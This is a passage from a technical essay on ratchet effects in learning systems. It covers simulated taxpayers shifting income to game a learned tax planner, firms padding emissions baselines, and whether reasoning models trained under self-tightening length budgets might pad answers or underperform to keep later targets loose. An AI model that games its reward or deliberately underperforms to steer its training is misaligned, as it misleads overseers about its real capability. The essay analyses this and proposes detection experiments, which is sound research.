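The rules of the simulation make such shifting easy. Income counts only when an agent receives coins, so an agent can gather wood and stone in one period and build in the next, much as Roy's workmates kept finished pieces back for another day. An agent also loses nothing by working hard in one period and resting in the next, because each unit of labor reduces utility by the same amount whenever the agent does it. Utility depends on accumulated coins, so a period with little income does not hurt an agent as it would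 a person with rent to pay, who would find shifting income harder.

Delayed income is worth less today, though. In the example, earning nothing now and 100 coins next period leaves 75 after tax, which is worth 61 today at a β of 0.82. Earning 50 in each period leaves 30 now and 30 later, which together are worth 55 today. If we count only coins and leave out the shared revenue, delaying income is worth more when β is above two-thirds.

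The planner learned alongside agents that gamed its tax rates, and in the 2020 experiments its schedule still scored 16 percent higher than the Saez formula on equality multiplied by total income.

### Playing the schedule or steering the planner

These agents exploited a schedule with uneven rates. A ratchet effect would also require agents to earn less in one period so that the planner would set lower rates in the next. This was possible because the planner's inputs include each agent's earnings from the previous period, and the planner has its own memory. But the tax systems in the experiments differed in more than one way, so comparing them would not isolate a ratchet effect.

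| Tax system | Rates | Response to one agent's latest income | Income shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Rise with income | None | Not observed |
| Saez formula | Mostly fall with income | Very slight | Observed |
| Learned planner | Mixed, with a cheap range at high incomes | Possible | Observed |
| Missing comparison | Fall with income | None | Unknown |

In the 2020 experiments, the Saez formula relied on an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes, which Zheng and colleagues drew from the 30,000 most recent incomes. Four agents with ten tax periods produce 40 incomes per episode, so the estimate pooled about 750 episodes and a single agent could hardly affect it. Agents still shifted income between periods, which suggests that the shape of the tax schedule was enough to motivate this. Agents facing the learned planner may also have been trying to influence it.

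The US schedule can't settle the question because its rates rise and it never adapts to taxpayers' behavior. The missing comparison is a fixed schedule with falling rates. Zheng and colleagues tested a fixed version of the planner's schedule on human participants through the online labor platform Mechanical Turk, but they analyzed equality, output and welfare rather than movements of income between periods.

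A replay experiment could isolate the ratchet effect. Researchers would freeze the trained planner and train two new groups of agents, one facing the live planner and the other receiving sequences of tax rates recorded from the first group's episodes. Both groups would face the same mix of rates, but only the first group's earnings could change later rates. If the first group earned less in the early periods than the second, the difference would measure how much income its agents gave up to influence the planner.

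Suppose the worker who can make ten units or six has a target that follows output at a λ of 0.5 for ten periods, with a β of 0.82. Hard work adds 4 units but takes effort worth 3. In the tenth period, the extra units keep their full value because no later target depends on them, so hard work is worthwhile. In the ninth, they raise the one remaining target, which reduces their value by 41 percent to about 2.4, so the worker should hold back. The same is true in every earlier period. In the replay experiment, a gap between the groups that lasted nine periods and closed in the tenth would therefore be good evidence of a ratchet effect.

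The gap might also be small, because the simulated taxpayers share one schedule, like workers with a common target. The most skilled agent has the best chance of moving the schedule because it earns the most.

Two simpler changes would help to interpret the result. If the planner could set only a single rate for all income, earning 50 coins in each of two periods would incur the same tax as earning 100 coins in one, and any remaining restraint would need another explanation. Researchers could also count reward only up to the end of the current tax period. Some swings in income might remain, because falling rates can make all-or-nothing work attractive even within one period. But a learner that ignored the next period would have no reason to leave wood and stone unused at the end of the current one.

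### Larger economies and other rules

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a later, larger simulation called TaxAI, a 2024 work by Mi and colleagues that is calibrated to US data and scaled up to ten thousand households. Its households also learned to avoid taxes. Rawat presents this as behavior that the smaller AI Economist simulation could not produce, although the survey also reports that the AI Economist's skilled agents avoided taxes across periods. The survey does not specify whether TaxAI's households moved income between periods or avoided tax in some other way.

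A larger population can remove the motive for a ratchet effect. In a 2025 successor that Rawat also describes, the government responds to the distribution of a thousand households, and the method treats each household as too small to affect that distribution. A household can still exploit uneven rates, but it gains nothing by earning less to influence the government.

*LLM Economist* (2025) replaces the small neural networks with language models. Each worker has an invented biography, is given its pre-tax income and adjusts how much it works. Another model searches for better tax rates. All of these models learn from rewards shown in their prompts.

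Any kind of gaming across periods should depend on how heavily agents weigh the future, but researchers have barely tested this. Rawat found no paper on macroeconomic simulation that varied the discount factor γ across a realistic range. Repeating the tax experiment with several values of γ would show whether agents shift less income when they give less weight to later periods.

Carbon markets offer a more direct case, because some of them base a company's permits on its own past emissions. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes this practice, called grandfathering, and notes that the emissions may come from a set baseline period. A company can't change its emissions in a year that is already over, but if the regulator keeps updating the baseline, emitting more this year brings more permits later. Suppose permits follow emissions by the same rule as the worker's target, with a λ of 0.5, a β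 of 0.82 and a steady permit price. Over a long horizon, later permits then repay 69 percent of the cost of an extra ton, so the company has much less reason to cut emissions.

*Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which firms could learn to pad their emissions to earn more permits later. Five firms produce goods, trade permits and invest in cleaner production over ten-year episodes, and the government hands out permits every year. One of the allocation rules is grandfathering, which bases permits on past emissions, but the paper describes firms' behavior only under permits based on company size and permits set by a learned government. Company size is fixed, so a firm cannot earn a larger allocation under the size-based rule by polluting. When the yearly total of permits shrank over time, firms produced less than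 under a constant total, which is a response to scarcity rather than to a ratchet. Comparing updated emissions baselines with frozen ones in the same simulation would show whether firms learn to pad their emissions.

*EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) models the European carbon market with power companies that learn to maximize their own profit and a policy-maker with its own observations, actions and rewards. The model would allow a similar comparison if the policy-maker's choices depended on each company's past emissions.

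Simulated contracts come closer to Starkey's situation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract* (2023), agents used Q-learning, a method that continually updates an estimate of how much each action will eventually earn. Across 1,000 simulations of each setting, when the learning rate was higher, the principal (the party that sets the terms) generally made more profit and the agent generally put in less effort. This resembles a ratchet effect, but the fall in effort could have other causes, because the learning rate controls how fast estimates change, not how much good work tightens the next contract.

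A principal may also have reason not to ratchet. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) analyzes a principal who deals with many agents and is tempted to break its promises to those who have revealed their abilities. Breaking them would stop all later agents from revealing theirs, and the fear of losing that information restrains the principal. A simulated planner could learn similar restraint if its reward covered enough later dealings, so if the agents did not hold back, that would not prove they lacked foresight.

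The clearest case of padding comes from electricity, though it involves planning rather than learning. Some power companies pay customers to use less on days when supply is tight, and they measure the reduction against a baseline set by the customer's recent consumption. *Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (2023) gives the example of California's grid operator, which averages consumption over the ten most recent ordinary days. Using one extra unit of electricity on an ordinary day therefore raises the baseline by a tenth of a unit until ten more ordinary days have passed.

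Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, worked out how a customer can maximize total payoff over many days. They proved that under the best plan, the customer never uses less electricity on ordinary days, or more on days with a payment, than they would without the program. Using extra on ordinary days can be worthwhile because a customer already using the preferred amount loses almost nothing by using slightly more, and the higher baseline may bring a larger payment later. They mention a stadium that turned on all its lights during the day to raise its baseline.

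Wang and Tang's customer wastes electricity on an ordinary day because the total it calculates also includes the later payment. If it counted only the ordinary day, it would have no reason to turn on the lights. Reinforcement learning can produce cross-period gaming in the same way when one return spans the periods, as the return did for the AI Economist's taxpayers. If each tax period had been a separate episode, the updates would not have credited an agent for tax it saved in the next period.

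## Reasoning models trained under a length budget that tightens with their own answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers usually train these models on short episodes, each consisting of a single answer. Rewarding only correctness often makes the working longer. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden et al., 2025) mentions two reasoning models that wrote more than 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?"

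Long answers are slow and expensive, so developers penalize length. Many compare each answer with a standard computed from the model's own answers. A short correct answer then tightens the standard, much as high output at the drill lowered the price paid for the job. A model that anticipated this might write longer answers than necessary to keep its later budgets loose.

### Standards taken from the model's own answers

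The simplest standards compare an answer's length with that of the other answers the model wrote to the same problem in the same round of training. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) adds 0.5 to the reward of the shortest answer if it is correct, subtracts 0.5 from that of the longest, and adjusts the rest by amounts in between, according to length. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

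Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, use the shortest correct sibling as the target. With the settings for their main 7-billion-parameter model, the reward is

$$r = 2c - 0.001\,|\ell - \ell^*|$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the answer's length in tokens, and ℓ\* is the target. If every sibling is wrong, the target is their average length. This rule keeps no record, but the network's weights survive from one round to the next. A model that has learned to write less therefore faces shorter siblings. In training, the target and the average distance from it both fell, mostly in the first 100 steps.

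Two other methods do keep a record. For each problem, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, store *h*, the length of the shortest correct answer the model has ever given. The reward is

$$r = c + \cos\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\ell}{h},\ \pi\right)\right)$$

except that the length term can't go below −0.7 for a correct answer or above zero for a wrong one. Suppose the record is 500 tokens and the model now solves the problem in 167. It earns 1.87. The record then drops to 167, and the next time the same answer earns only 1. An answer of 500 tokens, which used to earn 1, now earns 0.3.

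*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward. A correct answer earns 1 if it is no more than 10 percent longer than the record and 0.5 otherwise. A wrong answer earns nothing. In terms of the ratchet equation, both methods have a λ of 1 for improvements and 0 for shortfalls, so the standard can tighten but never loosen.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses length targets that can rise or fall during training. Its method, LASER-D, sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how often the model solves them. About every 20 training steps, it samples new answers to a few hundred questions and picks, for each group, the shortest target that should allow at least one complete, correct answer per question. With eight answers per question, the target must be long enough for a sixth of the answers to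 easy questions, a third of those to medium questions, and all of those to hard questions. Correct answers within the target earn an extra reward of 0.5.

Another method from Bian's team, *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026), cuts answers off at 4,096 tokens, or at 2,048 if any sibling answer solved the problem in fewer than that. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a milder rule that penalizes only answers longer than the median length of the correct siblings.

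Success can also increase the length penalty without changing a target length. Xiang and colleagues penalize each token more when more of the other answers sampled for the same problem are correct. Their model used about half as many tokens with little loss of accuracy, and it used 5.35 times as many on hard problems as on easy ones. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) combines a record of the shortest correct answer with a penalty that applies only when the model is solving the problem more often than it used to. In both cases, a model that took future rewards into account could keep the penalty low by getting some answers wrong.

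This table gives simple averages across each paper's mathematics tests. All four methods started from the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but the tests differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Length standard | Average tokens, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAPO, Huang and colleagues | Shortest correct answer so far | 7,710 → 3,937 | 64.1% → 62.2% |
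| LASER-D, Liu and colleagues | Length for each difficulty level, reset periodically | 10,177 → 3,520 | 56.9% → 60.3% |
| ExpThink, Bian and colleagues | Shortest correct answer so far, plus 10% | 8,038 → 2,901 | 47.8% → 49.8% |
| TRiMS, Bian and colleagues | Cut-off at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens | 8,132 → 1,336 | 47.9% → 51.1% |

### Why the update leaves out tomorrow's target

None of these models seems to have protected its budget, and the policy-gradient formula explains why a plain learner wouldn't. Take the worker's rule, in which the reward is output *A* minus the target *B*. Earlier episodes have already set *B* by the time the policy acts, so within this episode it is a constant. The expected update splits into two parts:

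$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A_t - B_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t)\big] - B_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t)\big]$$

The last expectation is zero, because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = \nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

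Making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The effects of adding a constant to every action's reward therefore cancel out. Today's target adds such a constant, so it doesn't change the average update.

Tomorrow's target doesn't affect today's update either. High output today raises the next target, but that target first appears in the next episode's reward, where it is a constant and the update concerns only the next action. To teach the policy to hold back, training would have to connect the next target with the action that raised it. If the return covered two episodes, with the second weighted by β, it would include −β times the next target. Since that target contains λ times today's output, each unit of output today would add 1 − βλ to the return, instead of the 1 it adds in single-episode training, where β is zero.

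The worker can make 10 units or 6. The reward is the bonus minus a penalty for effort, the target starts at 6, and λ is 0.5. The table shows the results for a policy that always chooses high effort.

| Episode | Target | Reward for high effort | Reward for low effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 9.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 1 |
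| Long run | 10 | −3 | −4 | 1 |

High effort always earns one point more than low effort, so each update makes it more likely in expectation. Yet the policy's reward falls from 1 to −3, while a policy that always chose low effort would have stayed at zero.

The same thing happens when the policy learns gradually. If it works hard with probability *p*, its average output is 6 + 4*p*, and the target settles at that level. The bonus then averages zero and the effort penalty averages 3*p*, so the long-run reward is −3*p*. Each update raises *p* and so lowers the long-run reward. An engineer who saw only the reward curve might conclude that training had failed, even though output had risen from six units to ten.

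Length rewards are usually less simple than this, because the target changes the difference in reward between two answers. In HAPO, a 167-token answer earns 0.87 more than a 500-token one when the record is 500 tokens, and 0.7 more when the record is 167. The current target therefore influences what the policy learns, but training still never accounts for an answer's effect on later targets.

A far-sighted learner could collect a larger total length bonus under HAPO by shortening its answers gradually, just as a machinist who expected a retiming after every good night would gain by improving slowly. Going straight from 500 tokens to 167 earns a bonus of 0.87 once, and repeating the 167-token answer earns no further bonus. Going from 500 tokens to 289 and then to 167 earns about 0.62 each time, or 1.23 in total. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this incentive exists but is hidden from a learner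 that counts one answer at a time.

### Good days and rising averages

The same algebra gives a more general answer to Carlsmith's worry that an unexpectedly good day might reinforce the generous policy that led to it. The earlier calculation assumed that the agent gives half the time and that good and bad days are equally likely, but the result doesn't depend on those numbers. Carlsmith compares learners of this kind to causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes.

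The 10 points inherited from a generous predecessor are already set when the agent chooses. They add equally to the reward for giving and for taking, so on average they contribute nothing to the update. This holds on each day separately, given everything that has already happened, including any earlier updates that made the agent more generous, so the policy doesn't have to stay fixed during training. Only the one extra point for taking contributes to the average update.

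The result is exact only for averages, and only when the current policy generated the actions. Many systems reuse answers from a slightly older version of the policy, and unless the algorithm fully corrects for this, the constant no longer cancels exactly. But these errors can go in either direction, and nothing in the algebra makes them consistently favor giving.

The baseline in the formula also rises as the policy improves, because it is roughly the average reward the policy has been getting. If an answer earns a reward of 0.6, training makes it more likely when the average is 0.5 but less likely once the average has reached 0.8. A worker judged against such a baseline might well slow down to keep it low.

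A policy has no incentive to keep its baseline low, because the baseline is a constant that cancels out of the average update. Engineers include it to reduce noise. A low baseline would make each good answer look better by comparison, but the policy doesn't accumulate these comparisons as reward. In a plain policy gradient, the worker's ratcheted target would act as a baseline. With a λ of 0.5, the target is a weighted average of past output, which is a common way to compute a baseline. This moving average can therefore help a policy learn to perform well, even though it would lead a patient worker to hold back.

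The baseline for a reasoning model is often the average reward of the siblings, as in the algorithm Kimi Team used. Each answer counts toward its own group's average, which slightly weakens the update. With eight independent siblings, the update is seven-eighths of its full size but points in the same direction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Yi and colleagues used, also divides by the spread of rewards in the group. The algebra is then no longer exact, but within a group an answer with a higher reward is still reinforced more strongly.

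### What a short answer does to its siblings

A length target that depends on the other answers in its group needs a separate argument, because it isn't fixed before the model answers. One short correct answer can tighten the target for the whole group. If training gave each answer credit for the group's total reward, the model would have a reason to avoid tightening the target.

Training doesn't. Suppose that two siblings are correct at 1,000 and 1,400 tokens, and that a third correct answer could be either 1,000 or 600 tokens long. Under Yi and colleagues' rule, the three answers would earn:

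| Length of the third answer | Its own reward | Siblings' rewards | Group total | Its reward above the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 and 1.6 | 5.6 | 0.13 |
| 600 | 2 | 1.6 and 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.40 |

The shorter answer earns nothing extra for itself and costs its siblings 0.8, yet it gets three times the push. Dividing by the spread of rewards narrows the gap, to 1.22 against 0.71, but doesn't reverse it. The reason is that the update subtracts the group's average. For a group of *k* answers, the weight on answer *i* is

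$$r_i - \bar r = \left(1-\frac1k\right) r_i - \frac1k\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

When scoring an answer, the update subtracts a share of the rewards of the other answers in its group, so an answer gains a little by lowering the others' rewards. Maximizing the group's total reward would require adding those rewards instead.

Coordinated padding would earn the group a much higher total. If all three answers were correct and 1,400 tokens long, each would match the shortest and earn the full 2 points, for a total of 6. Cardella and Depew's participants similarly held back together once they could talk. Although sibling answers share a policy, the update works against such coordination because it treats each answer separately and favors whichever is shortest.

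This effect is especially severe in TRiMS. A correct answer of 1,900 tokens lowers the cut-off for every sibling to 2,048, so a sibling that needed 3,000 tokens now fails. The short answer still earns its full reward, and the failures around it lower the average that training compares it against.

### Gaps that look like restraint

Roy measured how much he was holding back by comparing what he could make with what he turned in. Reasoning models can show a similar gap. Before designing ExpThink, Bian and colleagues trained a model for about 55 steps. Its average answer length fell only from about 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct answer recorded for each problem fell, on average, from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000. The model could apparently solve many problems in about a sixth of the tokens it normally used.

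A fixed policy would show a growing gap between the average length of its answers and the length of its shortest correct one, because the shortest length tends to fall as the number of attempts grows. The gap therefore isn't evidence of padding. In the work on TRiMS, Bian and colleagues sampled many answers to the same problems from models they were not training. The expected length of the shortest correct answer dropped substantially with more samples before levelling off.

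A record can also reflect luck. Suppose one answer in ten is a quick guess and one guess in ten is right. Each answer then has a 1 percent chance of setting a misleadingly low record, and the chance that at least one of 80 answers does so is about 55 percent. A manager could disregard an unusually good month as a fluke, but a rule that never loosens can't correct for a lucky answer. Huang and colleagues note that their method could use a mean or median instead of the minimum, which would reduce the effect of one lucky answer.

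TRiMS also produced a pattern resembling Roy's quota. On problems that the model could already solve in fewer than 2,048 tokens, training didn't shorten the answers. The reward is enough to explain this, even if the model doesn't anticipate later targets, because an 800-token answer earns no more than an 1,800-token one. The Chilean salespeople slowed down for the same reason after their commissions stopped rising.

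*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports training in which the budget tightened in stages. The share of answers over budget fell sharply and then rose again, because the budget was shrinking while the policy was still adapting. So a rise in over-budget answers isn't a sign that the policy is holding back to keep the budget from tightening.

The replay experiment proposed for the simulated taxpayers would work here too. Researchers could train one model on targets set from its own record and another on a copy of those targets. If the first model wrote longer answers than the second, it might be padding them to protect its budget. Under the policy-gradient argument, no such difference should appear when the targets come only from earlier rounds.

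### Answers that become too short

The more immediate danger is that a model will keep shortening its answers to meet a tightening budget until it can no longer solve the problems. Workers who hold back output also limit how far management can cut their rates. A short-sighted learner does not hold back, so designers have to limit the tightening themselves.

How much accuracy a model will give up for shorter answers depends on how much credit it loses when a correct answer runs over the target length. In ExpThink, such an answer earns half credit. If a long answer is right 90 percent of the time, it earns 0.45 on average, so a short one that is right only 50 percent of the time earns more. Bian and colleagues varied this credit on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their results for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME, a harder high-school contest, are below, along with the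 break-even accuracy for a short answer when a long one is right 90 percent of the time.

| Credit for a long correct answer | A short answer pays if it is right more than | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% |
| 0.7 | 63% of the time | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 45% of the time | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% |
| 0.3 | 27% of the time | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% |
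| 0 | 0% of the time | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% |

With no credit for answers over the target length, training destroyed much of the model's ability. A careful answer over the target earned the same reward as a wrong one, so even a short guess with a small chance of being right had a higher expected reward. Half credit prevented the collapse, but the model missed the gain of almost eight points on AIME that it made with a credit of 0.7.

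A fixed length penalty can cause over-compression even without a ratchet. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a small model trained with a fixed penalty of 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, its answers to grade-school problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. On these figures, its average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the shorter answers raised the reward by more than the lost accuracy lowered it.

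*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) helps explain why such penalties can work at first and then do damage. Early in training, the shorter answers in a group were more likely to be correct. This link weakened as training continued, and a larger penalty made training accuracy fall faster. The penalty first removed repetition and needless checking, but later began to remove useful work.

A standard based on correct answers gives some protection, because a wrong answer can't tighten it. Yi and colleagues removed this protection by using the shortest answer as the target, instead of the siblings' average length, whenever all the siblings were wrong. Training collapsed within 100 steps, even though they kept the reward for correctness. A floor on the target also helps. In LASER-D's most accurate run, the target could not fall below 4,096 tokens. When Liu and colleagues lowered the floor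 to 1,024, average accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.5 percent.

Most of the comparisons in the earlier table use the model before any further training, so the gains in accuracy may come partly from extra training on mathematics, which can improve accuracy by itself. To separate the effect of training from that of the brevity reward, Huang and colleagues trained a second copy of the model with no reward for brevity. Its accuracy rose from 64.1 to 66.0 percent, and its answers also became shorter, at 5,674 tokens. The HAPO model used 31 percent fewer tokens than that copy and was almost four points less accurate, about twice the loss measured against the original model.

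The losses may also appear on tasks outside the training set. Yi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved by about seven points on mathematics while using 62 percent fewer tokens. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its accuracy fell from 85.4 to 79.9 percent, and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 72.0 to 62.8 percent.

Small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The ExpThink and TRiMS papers both tested a rival method, LC-R1, on the same starting model. The model lost about 4 percent of its accuracy in the ExpThink tests and about 12 percent in the TRiMS tests. The gap between those two results is larger than most of the improvements either paper reports, but much too small to explain the collapse when long correct answers earned no reward.

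### When credit crosses the boundary

The argument that a plain policy gradient ignores later targets depends on the return ending with the episode. Some algorithms extend the return past that point by bootstrapping. They train a network to estimate each state's value, meaning the future reward from that state, and use the estimate in place of rewards that haven't arrived.

When a time limit interrupts an episode, designers have to decide what the value estimate should assume about the future. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If the task really ends at the limit, credit should stop there. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should keep counting the estimated value of the state in which the episode stopped:

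$$\text{task ends: } y = r \qquad\qquad \text{training pauses: } y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

Here *y* is the value the algorithm assigns to the last step, *r* is the final reward, and *v̂(s′)* is the estimated value of the next state.

Whether training counts reward past the time limit can greatly change behavior. In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for moving forward. When training counted only reward earned before the limit and the robot could tell how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, since falling would not reduce its reward. When training also counted the reward expected after the limit, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

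Continuing the credit is plainly better for a robot that should keep hopping. At Starkey's drill, the same choice would restore the reason to hold back. A designer might reasonably treat the end of the shift as a pause, because the job goes on tomorrow. But hard work raises tomorrow's target, which lowers the estimated value of tomorrow, and γ takes the place of β in the earlier formula. If γ is 0.9 from one night to the next and λ is 0.5, an extra unit is therefore worth 18 percent of its face value. Four extra units add about 0.73, while the effort subtracts 3, so the learner holds back.

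This can happen only if the value network's inputs include the target or something that reveals it. Otherwise, its estimate for tomorrow is the same whether the worker made ten units or six, so the estimate doesn't affect the comparison between them.

The length-budget methods avoid this problem more simply. Kimi Team left out the value network, and GRPO also scores complete answers against other answers to the same problem. An answer normally ends because the model has finished rather than because it was cut off. Even if a developer cut off a long answer and estimated the value of the rest, the estimate would cover the remainder of that problem and not the budget for the next one. Pardo and colleagues point out that REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, likewise uses complete returns instead of value estimates. Q-learning can stop being short-sighted in another way, even when it ignores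 all reward from later episodes.

Designers can also remove the boundary by training without resets. Pardo and colleagues mention this option for tasks with no natural end, but note that short episodes are often more efficient because they expose the learner to more varied situations. Without resets, only the discount factor limits how far into the future rewards can influence the learner's choices. If a night at the drill lasts 1,000 steps, a γ of 0.999 per step gives the next night a weight of about 0.37, just under the threshold of 0.4, so the learner works hard. At a γ of 0.9995, the weight is 0.61 and the learner holds back.

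## Learners selected by an outer loop, and the changes they cause in their own inputs

A learner can give up reward now for the sake of later episodes even if its designers limit every update to a single episode. A second process that compares whole learners and keeps the best ones is enough to cause this, because each learner's score already reflects how its earlier behavior changed its circumstances. Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move.

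### A ratchet with two moves

At each step the agent either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on that choice and on the one before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages zero.

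The dilemma's payoffs are those of a ratchet. If the worker who can make ten units or six has a target that depends only on the previous period's output, with a λ of 0.5, working hard gains him 1 today and loses him 2 tomorrow, exactly twice the figures in the dilemma. Defecting corresponds to working hard and cooperating to holding back, which is the better choice for anyone with a β above 0.5. Cooperation is the behavior the designers don't want here, so the names can mislead. They set training to count only present reward (a γ of zero), and a learner fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

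Unlike Starkey, who could think about what the Methods Department would do next, this agent observes nothing and has no memory. Its policy is a single adjustable number that sets its chance of defecting, and that chance doesn't depend on what happened in the previous step. If the agent ends up cooperating, something in the training procedure must have caused it.

Plain REINFORCE learners almost never learned to cooperate, as the policy-gradient argument predicts.

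A companion test uses forecasts instead of rewards. A system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if its forecast for one exceeds 0.5, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Forecasting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the later task easier, much as a worker might underperform one night to keep an easy target. Systems given plain training passed this test too.

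### What selection rewards

Population-based training (2017) trains many learners in parallel. After an interval of *T* steps, it ranks them, overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the policy, so a behavior that scores well can spread directly. In the dilemma, a learner's score was its reward on the last step of the interval.

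With this outer loop, learners often failed the test, although their own updates were still based only on present reward. Failure was more common with larger populations, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and with shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. With a short interval, selection happens more often and the learners' own updates have less time to undo the cooperation.

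A little algebra shows why the two processes pull in opposite directions. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability *q* at every step. It gains 1 whenever it cooperated at the previous step, pays 1/2 whenever it cooperates now, and loses a further 1/2 in every case. Its average reward is

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}q - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(q-1)$$

The outer loop compares learners with different values of *q*, and those with a higher *q* earn more. The inner update holds the first *q* fixed because it comes from a step that is already over. This leaves only the −½*q* term, so the update pushes *q* down. Both processes use the same rewards, but only the outer loop credits a learner for the position it left itself in.

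Krueger and colleagues found two ways an outer loop can give that credit. One is to count reward over more steps. When they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximized total reward over the last *T* steps, cooperation appeared only when *T* was greater than one. This fits the payoffs, since always cooperating earns *T*/2 − 1 more than always defecting from the same starting position. That difference is negative when *T* is one, zero when it is two and positive when it is larger.

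Population-based training produced cooperation even at an interval of one step, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is a correlation between a learner's present policy and the state it inherits. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it probably started from the better row of the table. Selection then credits its policy with the whole reward, including the part that came from starting in that row.

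To see how this can keep defection from spreading, Krueger and colleagues imagine five learners that all cooperate until one switches, with no inner updates and with selection after every step. They trace the first two steps. The rest follows from the payoffs:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | 1 overwrites 2 |
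| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | 2 overwrites 1, no change |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites 1, no change |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator overwrites 2 |

The defector scores best for one step and gains one copy. The effects of defecting then lower both defectors' scores, and cooperators replace them, even though no part of the procedure plans ahead.

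### Q-learning and the company an action keeps

Correlation can have this effect without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning with a γ of zero. Their version kept a running average of the reward that followed each action. At each step, it had a 10 percent chance of choosing at random and otherwise took the action with the higher average.

If both rows of the table came up equally often, defecting would average zero and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that picks the action with the higher average tends to repeat itself. When it keeps defecting, the first defection earns 1/2 and each later one earns −1/2, so the average for defecting falls. Once that average drops below the average for cooperating, the agent switches. Its first cooperative step earns −1 and the following ones earn zero. An occasional random defection then earns 1/2 and raises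 the average for defecting again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, with the agent cooperating most of the time.

The agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, and in ten of the full set of 30, which included those five. It was still cooperating in runs that lasted 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. Both averages stayed near −0.07 in these cases. By the formula above, an average reward of −0.07 corresponds to cooperating 86 percent of the time, which is within the observed range.

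Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of a defection that had gone badly and started it in the cooperative state. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a supposedly short-sighted algorithm can learn to cooperate, but it gives little reason to expect this often.

Policy gradients avoid the problem because they compare actions taken under the same policy after the same history, whereas Q-learning averages rewards from periods when the agent followed different policies. Carlsmith compared policy gradients to causal decision theory. Q-learning behaves more like evidential decision theory, which counts what an action indicates as well as what it causes. Here the action indicates which state the agent is probably in.

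A Q-learner at Starkey's drill that couldn't see the current price might learn to hold back in the same way. Its fast nights would mostly follow other fast nights, when the price was already low, and its slow nights would mostly follow slow ones, when the price was still good. The learner would then overestimate how well slow work paid, even if it had no model of anyone retiming the job.

### Moving learners between environments

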